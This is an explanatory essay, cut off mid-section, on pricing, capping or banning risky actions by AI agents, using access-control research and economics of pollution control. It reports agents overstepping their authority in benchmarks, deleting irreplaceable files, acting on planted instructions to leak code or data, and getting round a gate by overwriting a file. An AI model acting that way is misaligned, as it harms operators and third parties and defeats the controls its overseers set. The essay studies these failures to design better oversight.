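# Pricing risky capabilities to allocate autonomy among AI agents

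## What would it mean to put a price on a dangerous action?

Risk pricing is a proposed way of controlling what AI agents may do on an organisation's behalf. Most organisations control agents with permissions, which either allow or forbid an action such as sending payments. Under risk pricing, every action that could do lasting harm uses up part of a limited amount of risk, and an agent may take the action only if enough of that amount remains, or only if the action is worth its price. The idea predates AI agents. In 2004, a group of scientific advisers to the US government proposed building acceptable risk into access decisions, as Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) recount in *RATION*. Few organisations adopted the proposal, perhaps because ordinary permissions worked well enough for people.

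### Agents, tools and credentials

An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions through software tools to pursue a goal. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its parameters, and the surrounding software runs the function. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), tool calls now transfer funds, query databases, run code, send messages and hand tasks to other agents. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys agents and is responsible for what they do. An operator's fleet is all the agents acting for it.

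A tool call succeeds only if the receiving system accepts it, and engineers designed most of those systems to check requests from people and ordinary programs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes permissions, grants and credentials. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one folder of code. A grant is the decision that confers permissions. A credential is what the agent presents to use them, often a string of characters called a token. An agent may have its own identity and credentials, or it may borrow the authority of the user it works for. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, explains that agents usually find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol, which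 relies on an older standard, OAuth, for the tokens.

Granting permissions one at a time is tedious, so organisations bundle them into roles such as "reader" or "administrator". These roles are supposed to follow the principle of least privilege, that an agent should hold only the permissions its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle for computer systems in 1975. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that practice fell short because nobody could issue a human employee with new permissions for every task, so companies settled for roles. An AI agent's task arrives as text that software can read, which makes task-by-task permissions at least conceivable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly calls for granting only the minimum permissions the *current*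 task needs and changing them as the task evolves.

That minimum has to hold in several places at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, which recipient or amount the agent may enter, how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to a sub-agent. Even a detailed rule is still a binary permission, which allows or refuses a kind of action without regard to how much risk the agent or its fleet has already taken.

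### Too broad for one task, too narrow for the next

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa illustrate the first weakness of binary permissions with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in "repositories". With one common kind of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools. The extra access is dangerous because agents read text written by strangers. Security researchers have reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. A token that allowed only reading, and only in one repository, would have prevented the attack, but it would also have blocked the user's next request, to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

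Organisations tend to grant agents broad permissions, often without deciding to. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. When the job grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants wider access than it meant to and doesn't revisit it. Sometimes the access system can't grant anything narrower. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial firm that gave broad service-account permissions to agents doing customer-identity checks, because its access system couldn't tie a credential to one agent's task. The audit problem was that the agents held permissions they didn't use and that no role could justify.

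Figures on how common this is are patchy. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent "skills", the add-on packages that teach an agent a job, and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590 of them (just under 10%). Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen agents reach data they shouldn't have or start an action nobody had approved. These figures are self-reported, and the answers about visibility deserve some suspicion, since 84% of respondents also claimed to know how their AI systems reach data.

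The alternative is to give an agent narrow permissions at first and have a person approve each extension. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That rate suggests that the prompts rarely stop anything, though it doesn't by itself show that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been fine.

### What agents do with surplus authority

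Overly broad permissions would matter less if agents kept to the spirit of their instructions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task had an instruction, criteria for success and a list of actions outside the assignment. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there under the user's account. The researchers ran the tasks on four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). On matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in their instructions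 or surroundings (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

The experiment measures how agents behave when their permissions don't block a forbidden action, which is the situation that broad grants create. The one-in-five rate is not what to expect in a normal working week, because the tasks were derived from known failures and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden action possible.

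Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found similar behaviour in coding agents given harmless requests. When asked to tidy a folder, several agents also deleted an old file holding the only copy of a system's passwords. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in permissive frameworks, and in 0.2% to 4.5% in a framework that asks before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the framework. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios designed to draw out the same fault, reports a rate of 19.51%. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) documents that agents also often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Such behaviour also occurs outside laboratories. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report of an assistant that, while booking gym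 classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put the customer back.

The differences between frameworks are a reason to put the control outside the model, in a gate, which is trusted software that checks a proposed action and then executes it, refuses it, or replaces it with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. Whether the gate should use permissions or prices is a separate question, and some of this evidence counts against prices. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, 36.6% of the overstepping happened in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm. A gate that charged for expected harm would allow nearly all of that overstepping, so pricing can supplement a well-defined scope but can't replace it.

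### Permitted actions that add up

Even when permissions are set correctly, permitted actions can add up to harm. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent with authority to restart a service. A planted log entry leads it to restart the service repeatedly, and the service stays down even though each restart passes the check. They argue that access rules written for people could mostly ignore this problem because people act slowly, usually in good faith, and with some fear of the consequences, whereas agents act at machine speed and without fear. Harm can also add up across agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents that each stay within their own spending cap but together commit an operator to a seven-figure sum nobody approved.

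A series of actions can also do more harm than the sum of its steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary figures. Midway, an injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to email the report to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 960 similar requests, half of them violations. With a conventional approval prompt, reviewers approved 66 of 120 violating requests, or 55%. When the screen showed the user's original restriction and a linked history of the file, the approval rate for violating requests fell to 24.2%, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes a related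 case, in which an agent cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it.

A running total catches the restarts and the purchases. It would probably miss the invoices, where a single low-charge email causes the harm, unless the charge depended on where the attachment came from. The argument that effects add up therefore strongly supports budgets for quantities, but only weakly supports them for combinations, which usually need a prohibition.

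### A budget, a price and a market

A risk budget is a limit on the total risk that one agent or a fleet may take in a given period. An action's charge is the amount of the budget it uses. A budget alone doesn't determine which agents in a fleet get to take the risk. Putting a price on risk makes each agent weigh an action's value against the price of its risk. In an internal market, the operator hands out shares of the budget, called risk allowances, and lets agents trade them.

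An invented example shows the difference. An operator sets a budget of 10 units for the day, and three agents each propose one action:

| Action | Charge | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a software fix | 5 units | $5,000 |
| Delete an old database | 5 units | $3,000 |
| Pay a supplier early | 4 units | $1,000 |

If binary permissions allow all three kinds of action, all three go ahead and the fleet takes 14 units of risk. With a budget but no price, the gate might handle requests in the order they arrive. If the deletion and the payment come first, they use 9 units and the gate blocks the fix, the most valuable of the three. The operator stays within its limit and gains $4,000.

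Now suppose the operator charges $400 per unit of risk, and agents act only when an action's value exceeds its cost. The payment would cost $1,600 and is worth only $1,000, so it doesn't go ahead. The fix and the deletion are each worth more than their $2,000 cost, so both go ahead, using exactly 10 units and bringing in $8,000 in total. Any price between $250 and $600 gives the same result. Below that range, the agents would use more risk than the budget allows, and just above it, half the budget goes unused, so someone has to find a price within the range.

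In a market, the operator doesn't have to work out the price. Suppose the fix agent and the deletion agent receive 3 units each and the payment agent receives 4. Without trading, only the payment agent has enough units to act. If the agents can trade, the payment agent gains more by selling its 4 units for $1,600 than by making a payment worth $1,000. The other two agents buy 2 units each and can then act.

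The dollars can be just bookkeeping entries within one organisation. But a price influences only an agent that takes costs into account, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa concede that an agent "has no inherent reason to conserve its budget". Some early evidence is encouraging. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) found that displaying each tool's privilege and cost reduced how often agents chose needlessly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points.

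Several systems that sound like pricing are budgets. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's gate adds each action's residual loss, the harm that remains after refunds, rollbacks and other recovery, to a shared total and denies any action that would take the total over the limit. It can hold back low-value work when little of the budget is left, but it does this by administrative rule rather than by price. Du and colleagues keep separate running totals, for instance of emails sent or of calls that modify data. Some totals have hard limits set by the user's request. Others have thresholds based on past runs of similar tasks, and when an agent crosses one, the monitor asks it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half, so these thresholds slow the agent more than they limit it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa do propose a price, payable for each minute an agent holds extra authority, but their proposal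 doesn't include trading. For a market, they cite a 2008 scheme in which human employees could buy risk tokens.

Risk pricing applies to what agents inside one operator's fleet are permitted to do. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* distinguishes this from what an agent could do given its abilities and what it can do given its access. The paper covers a different subject, agents that participate in the wider economy, with bank accounts and services to sell. Risk pricing is also separate from what AI companies charge their customers. Subscriptions and usage fees pay for computing, and the command that deletes a production database takes almost no computing to generate.

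### What a scheme has to settle

The operator must first decide what to charge for, and proposed schemes differ on this. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's scheme charges an agent that holds write access for an hour without using it, but Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's does not. *Ajar* (2026) scores defences rather than charging agents, but its weights give some idea of how steep a price scale might be. It gives a reversible private draft a weight of 1 and an irreversible action that involves funds or an outsider a weight of 27.

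Someone must also set the limit. It is the amount of loss the operator is willing to accept, so it can't be calculated from facts about the agents. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, whom Zorz interviewed, wants the business leader who approved an agent's use to be responsible for the outcome, and the security chief to be responsible for what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. A risk budget falls partly under both roles, which makes it awkward to assign.

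The way the operator divides the risk allowance among the agents also matters. In the example above, the same three agents under the same limit yielded anything from $1,000 to $8,000, depending only on that division.

Some actions should be under a ceiling, a prohibition that no budget or price can override. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out that a disclosure can happen in seconds, so limiting how long an agent holds an authority does little to limit the damage. When nobody can undo the misuse of an authority, they would put it under the ceiling or require a person's approval for each use. In their coding example, the agent cannot delete a repository no matter how much of its budget is left.

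## When should a dangerous action have a price, a cap or a ban?

For about a century, economists have debated when to price, cap or ban harmful activities, mostly pollution. A price puts a charge on each unit of harm but lets the total vary. A cap, such as a risk budget, limits the total, and a ban sets that limit at zero. Much of the theory carries over to AI agents, but it assumes that decision-makers want to avoid paying, which may not be true of an agent.

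### Harm that falls on someone else

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. A factory owner saves money by burning cheap coal, while the neighbours breathe the smoke. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such activities in proportion to the harm they do, to give the owner a reason to weigh the smoke against the savings. *The Instruments for Environmental Policy* (Oates and Baumol, 1975) called the case for such charges "a very compelling one", at least in principle.

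The same problem arises inside a fleet. An agent that tidies one team's storage may delete a file that another team needs. The operator gets the benefit and bears the loss, but the agent is instructed only to tidy. A charge on deletions applies Pigou's tax within one organisation.

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Ronald Coase objected to Pigou's reasoning. Coase argued that stopping the factory harms its owner just as the smoke harms the neighbours, and that the neighbours may be able to avoid the harm more cheaply than the factory can. If the two sides could bargain freely, they would reach an efficient arrangement whoever held the legal right at the start. A rapidly growing group of scholars then applied economics to law, as Kennedy and Fisher (2006) recount in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi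 and Melamed (1972) pointed out that Coase's result requires perfect knowledge, costless negotiation and a way to exclude people who would enjoy a bargain without contributing to it.

Among software agents, which can negotiate quickly and cheaply, missing knowledge is a larger obstacle to Coase's bargaining solution than the cost of negotiating. An agent about to delete a database often can't tell who depends on it, and a customer whose records might leak takes no part in the negotiation. Where bargaining fails, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. In a fleet, that may be the team that configured the agent rather than the agent itself.

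### Consent, compensation and prohibition

Calabresi and Melamed's main contribution was to separate two decisions. The law first decides who has an entitlement, for example to clean air or to a piece of land. It then decides how to protect that entitlement, and they described three ways:

- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts.
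- Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a price that a court or other public body sets, even if the holder would have refused.
- Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell at all.

Property rules, liability rules and inalienability correspond roughly to permission, price and ban. When an agent must get a data owner's approval before deleting the data, the owner has a veto, as under a property rule. When the agent may delete the data after paying a charge set by the operator, the arrangement resembles a liability rule. A ceiling resembles inalienability, because even the owner's consent can't override it. Unlike damages, which compensate the victim, a charge usually just reduces a number in the operator's accounts.

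"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" uses an invented tract of land to show how requiring every owner's permission can block a worthwhile trade. A thousand owners each value their parcel at $8,000, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 to turn the land into a park. The park would be worth $10 million to the townspeople, and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so everyone could gain. But the park may never be built, because owners can hold out for a share of the surplus and townspeople can pretend not to want it. A public body that sets the price avoids both problems. An operator that required every affected team to approve every software deployment would face similar delays, and charging for deployments instead would let the valuable ones go ahead.

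The weakness of a liability rule is that the official price may be wrong. Calabresi and Melamed use this point to explain why the law penalizes a thief beyond the value of the stolen goods. A thief willing to pay an official estimate may still value the goods less than the owner does, and if thieves could always pay the estimate, every property rule would become a liability rule. The same reasoning applies to agents. An agent that pays the charge for deleting a file has followed the rules. If an agent breaks them by deleting the file without passing through the gate, billing it only for the missed charge would make evasion another option it could pay for.

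### Weitzman's comparison of prices and caps

An operator that allows a risky activity can set a price and let the agents choose how much risk to take, or it can cap the risk directly. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out when each does better. With complete knowledge the two are equivalent, because for every cap there is a price that leads to the same total risk. Finding the right price also takes the same information as finding the right cap, so any advantage of one over the other must come from uncertainty.

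Weitzman's model concerns the supply of something good, such as clean air. For a fleet, that good is restraint, measured in units of risk the agents don't take. Its cost is the useful work forgone, and its benefit is the harm avoided. Agents give up their least valuable risky actions first, so each further unit of restraint sacrifices more useful work than the one before. C'' is the slope of this rising marginal cost. The marginal benefit falls as restraint increases, so its slope, B'', is negative. A strongly negative B'' means that each extra unit of risk does much more harm than the one before.

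The operator has to set the price or cap before it knows how valuable the day's risky work will be. In the model, a random shock with mean zero and variance s² shifts the marginal cost of restraint. Under a cap, restraint stays at the level the operator set. Under a price, agents adjust their restraint until its marginal cost equals the price, so a shock of size *a* changes restraint by −*a*/C''.

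This adjustment has two effects. Agents take more risk on days when risky work is especially valuable and less on other days, which saves work worth s²/(2C'') on average. But the total risk now varies, and because harm accelerates, the high-risk days add more harm than the low-risk days remove. The average extra harm is −B''s²/(2C''²). Subtracting the extra harm from the saving gives the advantage of a price over a cap:

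Δ = (s² / 2C''²)(B'' + C'')

Suppose the shock raises or lowers marginal cost by 2 with equal probability, so s² = 4, and C'' = 2. Under a price, restraint rises or falls by one unit, which saves work worth 1 on average. If B'' = −1, the extra harm is 0.5 and the price is better by 0.5. If B'' = −5, the extra harm is 2.5 and the cap is better by 1.5.

The choice therefore depends on which curve is steeper. Larger cost shocks widen the gap between the two instruments but don't change which one is better. If uncertainty about the level of harm is unrelated to the cost shock, it affects both instruments equally and drops out of the formula.

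Small customer refunds are a good candidate for a price. The hundredth mistaken refund of the day costs about as much as the first, so marginal harm is nearly constant. Deleting copies of a file is a good candidate for a cap, since losing one of five backups does little damage but losing all five is a disaster. Weitzman's examples of marginal benefits that change sharply near a threshold include keeping river pollution below the level that makes the water unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering to pay for rescue flights would efficiently find the cheapest ones, but too few aircraft might arrive.

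A price also performs badly when marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small error in the price then causes a large change in the total. If a thousand copies of one agent each have an action worth $10 per unit of risk, they all act at a price of $9.99 and none acts at $10.01. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than caps can. He also expected cautious planners to prefer caps when they don't know the slopes well, which is the usual situation for operators.

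### Shocks that hit many agents at once

The formula is a local approximation that treats both marginal curves as straight lines near the best outcome. It assumes that there is a single profit-maximising producer and that shocks to the value of work are independent of shocks to harm. The second assumption is doubtful for AI agents.

During an outage, an urgent fix is worth more than usual, but a botched one does more damage because the backup systems are already in use. Weitzman showed that this positive correlation favours the cap. If *k* is the covariance between the two shocks, the price's advantage falls by *k*/C''. In the example with B'' = −1, a covariance of 1 reduces the advantage from 0.5 to zero, and any higher covariance makes the cap better. A negative correlation favours the price, which might be the case for overnight maintenance if agents have the most useful work when the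 fewest customers would notice a failure.

A planted instruction can make a harmful action look valuable to the agent. A price wouldn't stop an agent that believed this false value. A cap would at least limit the number of actions of that type, although it would restrict good and bad ones alike.

The number of agents matters too. Weitzman compared a uniform price with separate quotas for *n* similar producers and found that independent shocks strengthen the case for a price. High and low shocks partly cancel out, so the total varies less, and the price moves the activity to whichever producer can do it most cheaply. With B'' = −5 and the other numbers unchanged, the cap beats the price by 1.5 for one agent, but the price beats the cap by 0.75 for ten agents with independent shocks. The price loses its advantage once the correlation between the agents' shocks reaches one third. Agents built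 on the same model and reading the same instructions could easily exceed that. A common trigger, which is an event or instruction that makes many agents take similar risks at once, pushes the correlation towards 1, where the ten agents behave like one.

A cap can also fix the total and let producers trade shares of it. Weitzman noted in a footnote that this would be better still, and credited the idea to the economist J. H. Dales. In the example with ten independent agents, a tradable cap beats separate quotas by 0.9, while a price beats them by 0.75. This advantage is the basic theoretical argument for risk allowances that agents can trade.

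Trading makes sense only if one unit of risk can substitute for another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis and finds that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are imperfect substitutes. It also finds that tradable quotas are never the best instrument when the benefits of controlling each good are independent. Mistaken payments and mistaken refunds take money from the same bank account, so they could share a budget. A leak of medical records does the same damage no matter how few payments went wrong that day, which is a reason to limit leaks separately.

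How strongly producers respond to a price may also be uncertain. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty multiplies the extra harm by 1 + δ², where δ² measures the variance of the response relative to its average. In the example with B'' = −1, the price loses its whole advantage when δ² = 1.

### Changing the limit as conditions change

The choice between a price and a cap would matter much less if an operator could update either one continuously and agents responded at once. Weitzman made this point, and fast updates are easier in software than for a government. But agents also act quickly, and an operator that revises its prices every ten minutes may be slow compared with a fleet that can delete a thousand files in a minute.

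Economists disagree about whether to let firms save unused allowances. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, found that if firms can trade allowances over time, a government can reach the best outcome in every period by updating the cap. In their model, prices that stay fixed between updates are never better than caps. Weitzman, in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, assumed instead that firms know their future costs two full periods before regulators can act on them. Under that assumption, either a fixed price or a fixed cap beats letting firms save and borrow allowances. A fleet may resemble Weitzman's case, since agents often learn about local conditions before the operator does. Letting agents save allowances is also risky because they could use a month's worth during one outage.

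Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that his 1974 rule still holds when several regulators act strategically, provided their uncertainties are independent. But Baldursson (2004) re-examined the choice between taxes and quotas with irreversible decisions and got results that differ from those of the simpler model. Because the most worrying agent actions are irreversible, an operator can use the 1974 formula to identify which considerations matter but shouldn't rely on it to calculate an answer.

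Weitzman also doubted that internal prices work well in practice. He observed that companies almost never allocate their own resources by setting prices and letting divisions maximise profit, and that Ford and General Motors had tried limited versions and abandoned them. BP's internal emissions market was a later exception. Weitzman conceded that this pattern isn't conclusive, because companies may exist to handle activities that prices coordinate badly.

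### What carbon pricing adds

Governments have tested both instruments on a large scale through carbon pricing. A carbon tax, such as the one Sweden introduced in 1991, fixes the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide and lets emissions vary. The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, caps the number of emission allowances and lets their price vary. Companies must hold one allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can trade allowances with each other.

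Emissions in the sectors covered by the EU's emissions trading system fell 1.3% in 2025 and have halved since 2005, according to European Commission data in Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). The carbon market caused only part of this. The Brussels Times' *EU power, industry emissions fall as carbon trading system expands* reports that growth in wind and solar power and a shift from coal to gas contributed to a 9% fall in 2024. The carbon price encouraged both changes, but so did subsidies, fuel prices and other policies.

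Because the quantity of allowances is fixed, shocks have changed their price instead. Allowances were nearly worthless in 2007, after governments had issued too many, and cost more than €100 in early 2023. Analysts quoted by S&P Global (2026) expected average prices of €68 in the second quarter of 2026 and €72 in the third, with "regulatory uncertainty and intervention risk" limiting any rise. Similar swings inside a fleet could mislead agents, because the price of risk might fall almost to zero on a quiet day even though a deleted database would be just as hard to replace.

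A hybrid can limit these swings. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposes a scheme in which firms trade licences to pollute, pay a fixed fee for any pollution their licences don't cover, and receive a smaller payment for each unused licence. No firm will pay more for a licence than the fee, or sell one for less than the payment, so the two amounts set a maximum and a minimum price. The scheme works like a cap between those limits and like a tax at either one. Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2003) concludes from the literature that hybrids are more efficient than a tax or a cap alone when costs are uncertain. However, *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) observes that regulators rarely use the more inventive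 designs in this literature.

The EU has moved towards a hybrid by adding reserves. Its market stability reserve takes surplus allowances off the market and releases them when supply is tight. A second trading system, for buildings and road transport, will start in 2028 with its own reserve. *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that this reserve can release 40 million allowances, up from 20 million, when the price passes €45 a tonne in 2020 prices. This is a soft maximum, because the price can keep rising once the extra allowances run out.

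A limited reserve seems better for a risk budget than an unlimited one. Suppose an operator sets a daily budget of 10 units of risk and offers up to 3 more at $1,000 each. During an outage, when agents have work worth $1,500 per unit, they can buy all 3, bringing the fleet's total to 13. If the operator sold extra units without limit, it would no longer know the most risk the fleet could take in a day, and it would sell the most on days when a common trigger had made the whole fleet dangerous.

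The EU's experience also shows that a cap comes under pressure once it becomes costly. In response to high energy prices, the European Commission proposed an indefinite halt to cancelling surplus allowances in the reserve. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) describes the compromise of 20 October, which keeps cancellation but raises the threshold for it from 400 million allowances to 700 million. Other proposed changes would let companies keep free permits for longer and use international carbon credits from 2036, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reports that environmental groups warned in November that a leaked compromise along these lines could undermine the EU's 2040 climate goals. Weitzman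 worried that an agency in charge of prices might end up "caving in to special interest groups", and caps are open to the same pressure. An operator should expect its business teams to ask for a bigger risk budget whenever the current one stops them doing something profitable.

### What should not be for sale

Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) gives a test for which actions should have no price. A price is what someone pays for doing something allowed, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Under this test, lawmakers should use prices when they can measure the harm an activity causes but don't know how much of the activity is right. They should use sanctions when they know what people ought to do but can't measure the harm of departing from it. In *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System* (2014), De Geest says a price is suitable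 when the best amount of the activity is above zero, and a sanction when it is zero.

Both tests give clear answers in easy cases involving agents. An operator wants some old databases deleted but doesn't know exactly how many, so it can put a price on deletions. It never wants an agent to switch off its own activity log, so it can ban that. It may also know that an agent should make a backup before deleting anything, but not how much loss to expect from each missing backup. A gate can check for a backup far more reliably than it can estimate that loss, so requiring one makes more sense than charging for skipping it.

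Sanctions work differently on agents than on people. The law punishes theft afterwards because it usually can't prevent it. With an agent, a gate can block a banned action beforehand, so the ban can work even if the agent doesn't fear punishment, as long as the gate detects the action. An agent barred from deleting a file might get around the gate by overwriting the file with an empty one.

Pricing actions by their expected harm can allow a series of them that eventually bankrupts the operator. Suppose an action earns $20 and has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a $100 million loss, which would bankrupt the company. The expected loss is $10, less than the action earns, so the operator would allow it. If a fleet of agents takes the action 10,000 times a day, the company has about a 31% chance of going bankrupt within a year. A cap of 100 a day would reduce that chance to about 0.4%.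 This example supports a cap more than a ban, as long as the one-in-ten-million figure is right. The case for a ban is strongest when nobody can estimate the probability or put an upper limit on the loss, because the operator then has no sound basis for setting a price or a cap.

Charging an agent for damage after it happens deters the agent only if it has enough left to lose. Suppose an agent has 10 units of budget left and is considering a payment with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units. The expected harm is 10 units. If the operator waits and bills for the actual damage, the agent can lose at most its remaining 10 units, so its expected penalty is 0.1 units, a hundredth of the expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it also affects small companies that do dangerous work.

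Collecting the charge in advance solves much of the problem. The gate takes 10 units before the payment, so the agent has to decide whether the payment is worth 10 units. But the charge depends on an estimate of the chance of loss. If the true chance is 10% rather than 1%, the agent has paid a tenth of the proper charge and the operator can't recover the rest. For actions with large losses and poor estimates, the operator is safer banning the action or charging a team that has a real budget and can change how the agent works.

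**Harms with no common unit.** A single risk budget needs a way to compare a mistaken payment with a leaked medical record. Calabresi and Melamed thought some harms can't be valued in an acceptably objective way. They discuss selling a kidney or selling oneself into slavery, where part of the harm is the distress of other people who find the sale wrong. The law can't put a sensible price on that distress, so it must either ignore it or forbid the sale. An operator can always assign a number to a leaked record, but the patient hasn't agreed to that number and may have a legal right that applies regardless of it.

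They gave two further reasons for bans that don't depend on unmeasurable harm. If the proper price would be so high that nobody would pay it, calculating it is a waste of money. People also sometimes bind themselves in advance because they expect to be tempted, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. An operator might likewise forbid agents to move its emergency cash because it knows that when things go wrong, someone will argue persuasively for an exception.

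### The price of a ban

The usual argument against a ban is that it also sets an implicit price on risk. An operator that forbids an action worth $50,000 that would use 5 units of risk is acting as though each unit costs at least $10,000. If its other agents pay $400 a unit, the operator is giving up $50,000 of work to avoid an amount of risk that it accepts elsewhere for $2,000. Either the 5-unit charge badly understates the harm or the ban is a mistake.

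Refusing to act can also do harm directly. Forbidding an agent to restart a hospital's booking system prevents it from causing an outage with a badly timed restart, but also from ending an outage by restarting the system. Calabresi and Melamed accepted that a total ban on pollution would be unrealistic, and that lawmakers won't always value a hard-to-measure harm enough to justify forbidding the activity that causes it. They also warned that a ban presented as protecting everyone can quietly benefit a particular group. A security team, for example, gets the blame for accidents but little of the credit for useful work, so it has reason to forbid too much.

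One remedy follows from a fourth rule that Calabresi and Melamed added for pollution, which lets neighbours stop a factory if they compensate its owner. An operator could let its security team ban any action but deduct the value of the lost work from that team's budget. The team would then have to consider the value of the work its bans prevent, but it might also start allowing actions it should ban, particularly if lost work is easier to measure than the harm a ban prevents.

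The reply is a good reason for operators to examine their bans, but a much weaker reason to replace them with prices. The $10,000 figure is useful only if the 5-unit charge is roughly right, and the actions that most warrant a ban are those for which nobody can calculate a reliable charge. An operator can still record what each ban blocks and review the list at a calm moment. It should also check how the blocked work gets done. If a human employee takes over the action, the ban has replaced the agent's error rate with a person's. If the action goes to an approval prompt instead, the ban may have changed very little, since users accepted prompts of this kind 93% of the time.

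## How is a shadow price for shared risk found?

A shadow price is the value an operator would gain from relaxing a limit, here its risk budget, by one small unit. When every agent pays that price for the risk it takes, the agents' separate decisions can add up to the best use of the whole budget. The operator can find the price without knowing what each agent's work is worth. It announces a price, asks the agents how much risk they want at that price, and adjusts the price in response.

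### Deriving the price

Let rᵢ be the risk that agent *i* takes, Vᵢ(rᵢ) the value of the work it does with that risk, and R the budget. The operator wants the largest possible total value, ΣVᵢ(rᵢ), while keeping total risk, Σrᵢ, at or below R. The standard method, due to the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, subtracts a charge *p* for every unit of risk above the budget:

L = ΣVᵢ(rᵢ) − p(Σrᵢ − R)

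Mathematicians call L the Lagrangian and *p* a Lagrange multiplier. At the best allocation, no small change in any agent's risk can increase L. For every agent that takes some risk, this means that

Vᵢ′(rᵢ) = p

where Vᵢ′ is the agent's marginal value, the extra value per unit from taking slightly more risk. An agent takes no risk if even its first unit is worth less than *p*. If a little more risk were worth 7 per unit to one agent and 3 to another, the operator could gain by moving some from the second to the first, so at the best allocation these values have to match. Also, *p* can be above zero only if the agents use the whole budget, because extra room is worthless to an operator that already has room to spare.

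Rearranging the terms gives the reason one price can coordinate agents that know only their own tasks:

L = Σ[Vᵢ(rᵢ) − p·rᵢ] + pR

Each bracket involves only one agent's work and risk, and pR is fixed. So each agent can maximise its own bracket, the value of its work minus what it pays for its risk, without knowing anything about the others.

If the agents' choices at some price use exactly the R units of risk in the budget, no other allocation within the budget has a higher total value. Each agent has already chosen the option with the highest value after payment, so another allocation can't have a higher total after payment. It also can't have higher total payments, since it uses no more risk. Its total value is the sum of the two, so it can't be higher. This argument works for any kind of task, but it assumes that such a price exists, which is certain if each agent's marginal value falls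 smoothly as it takes more risk.

### Three agents and eight units

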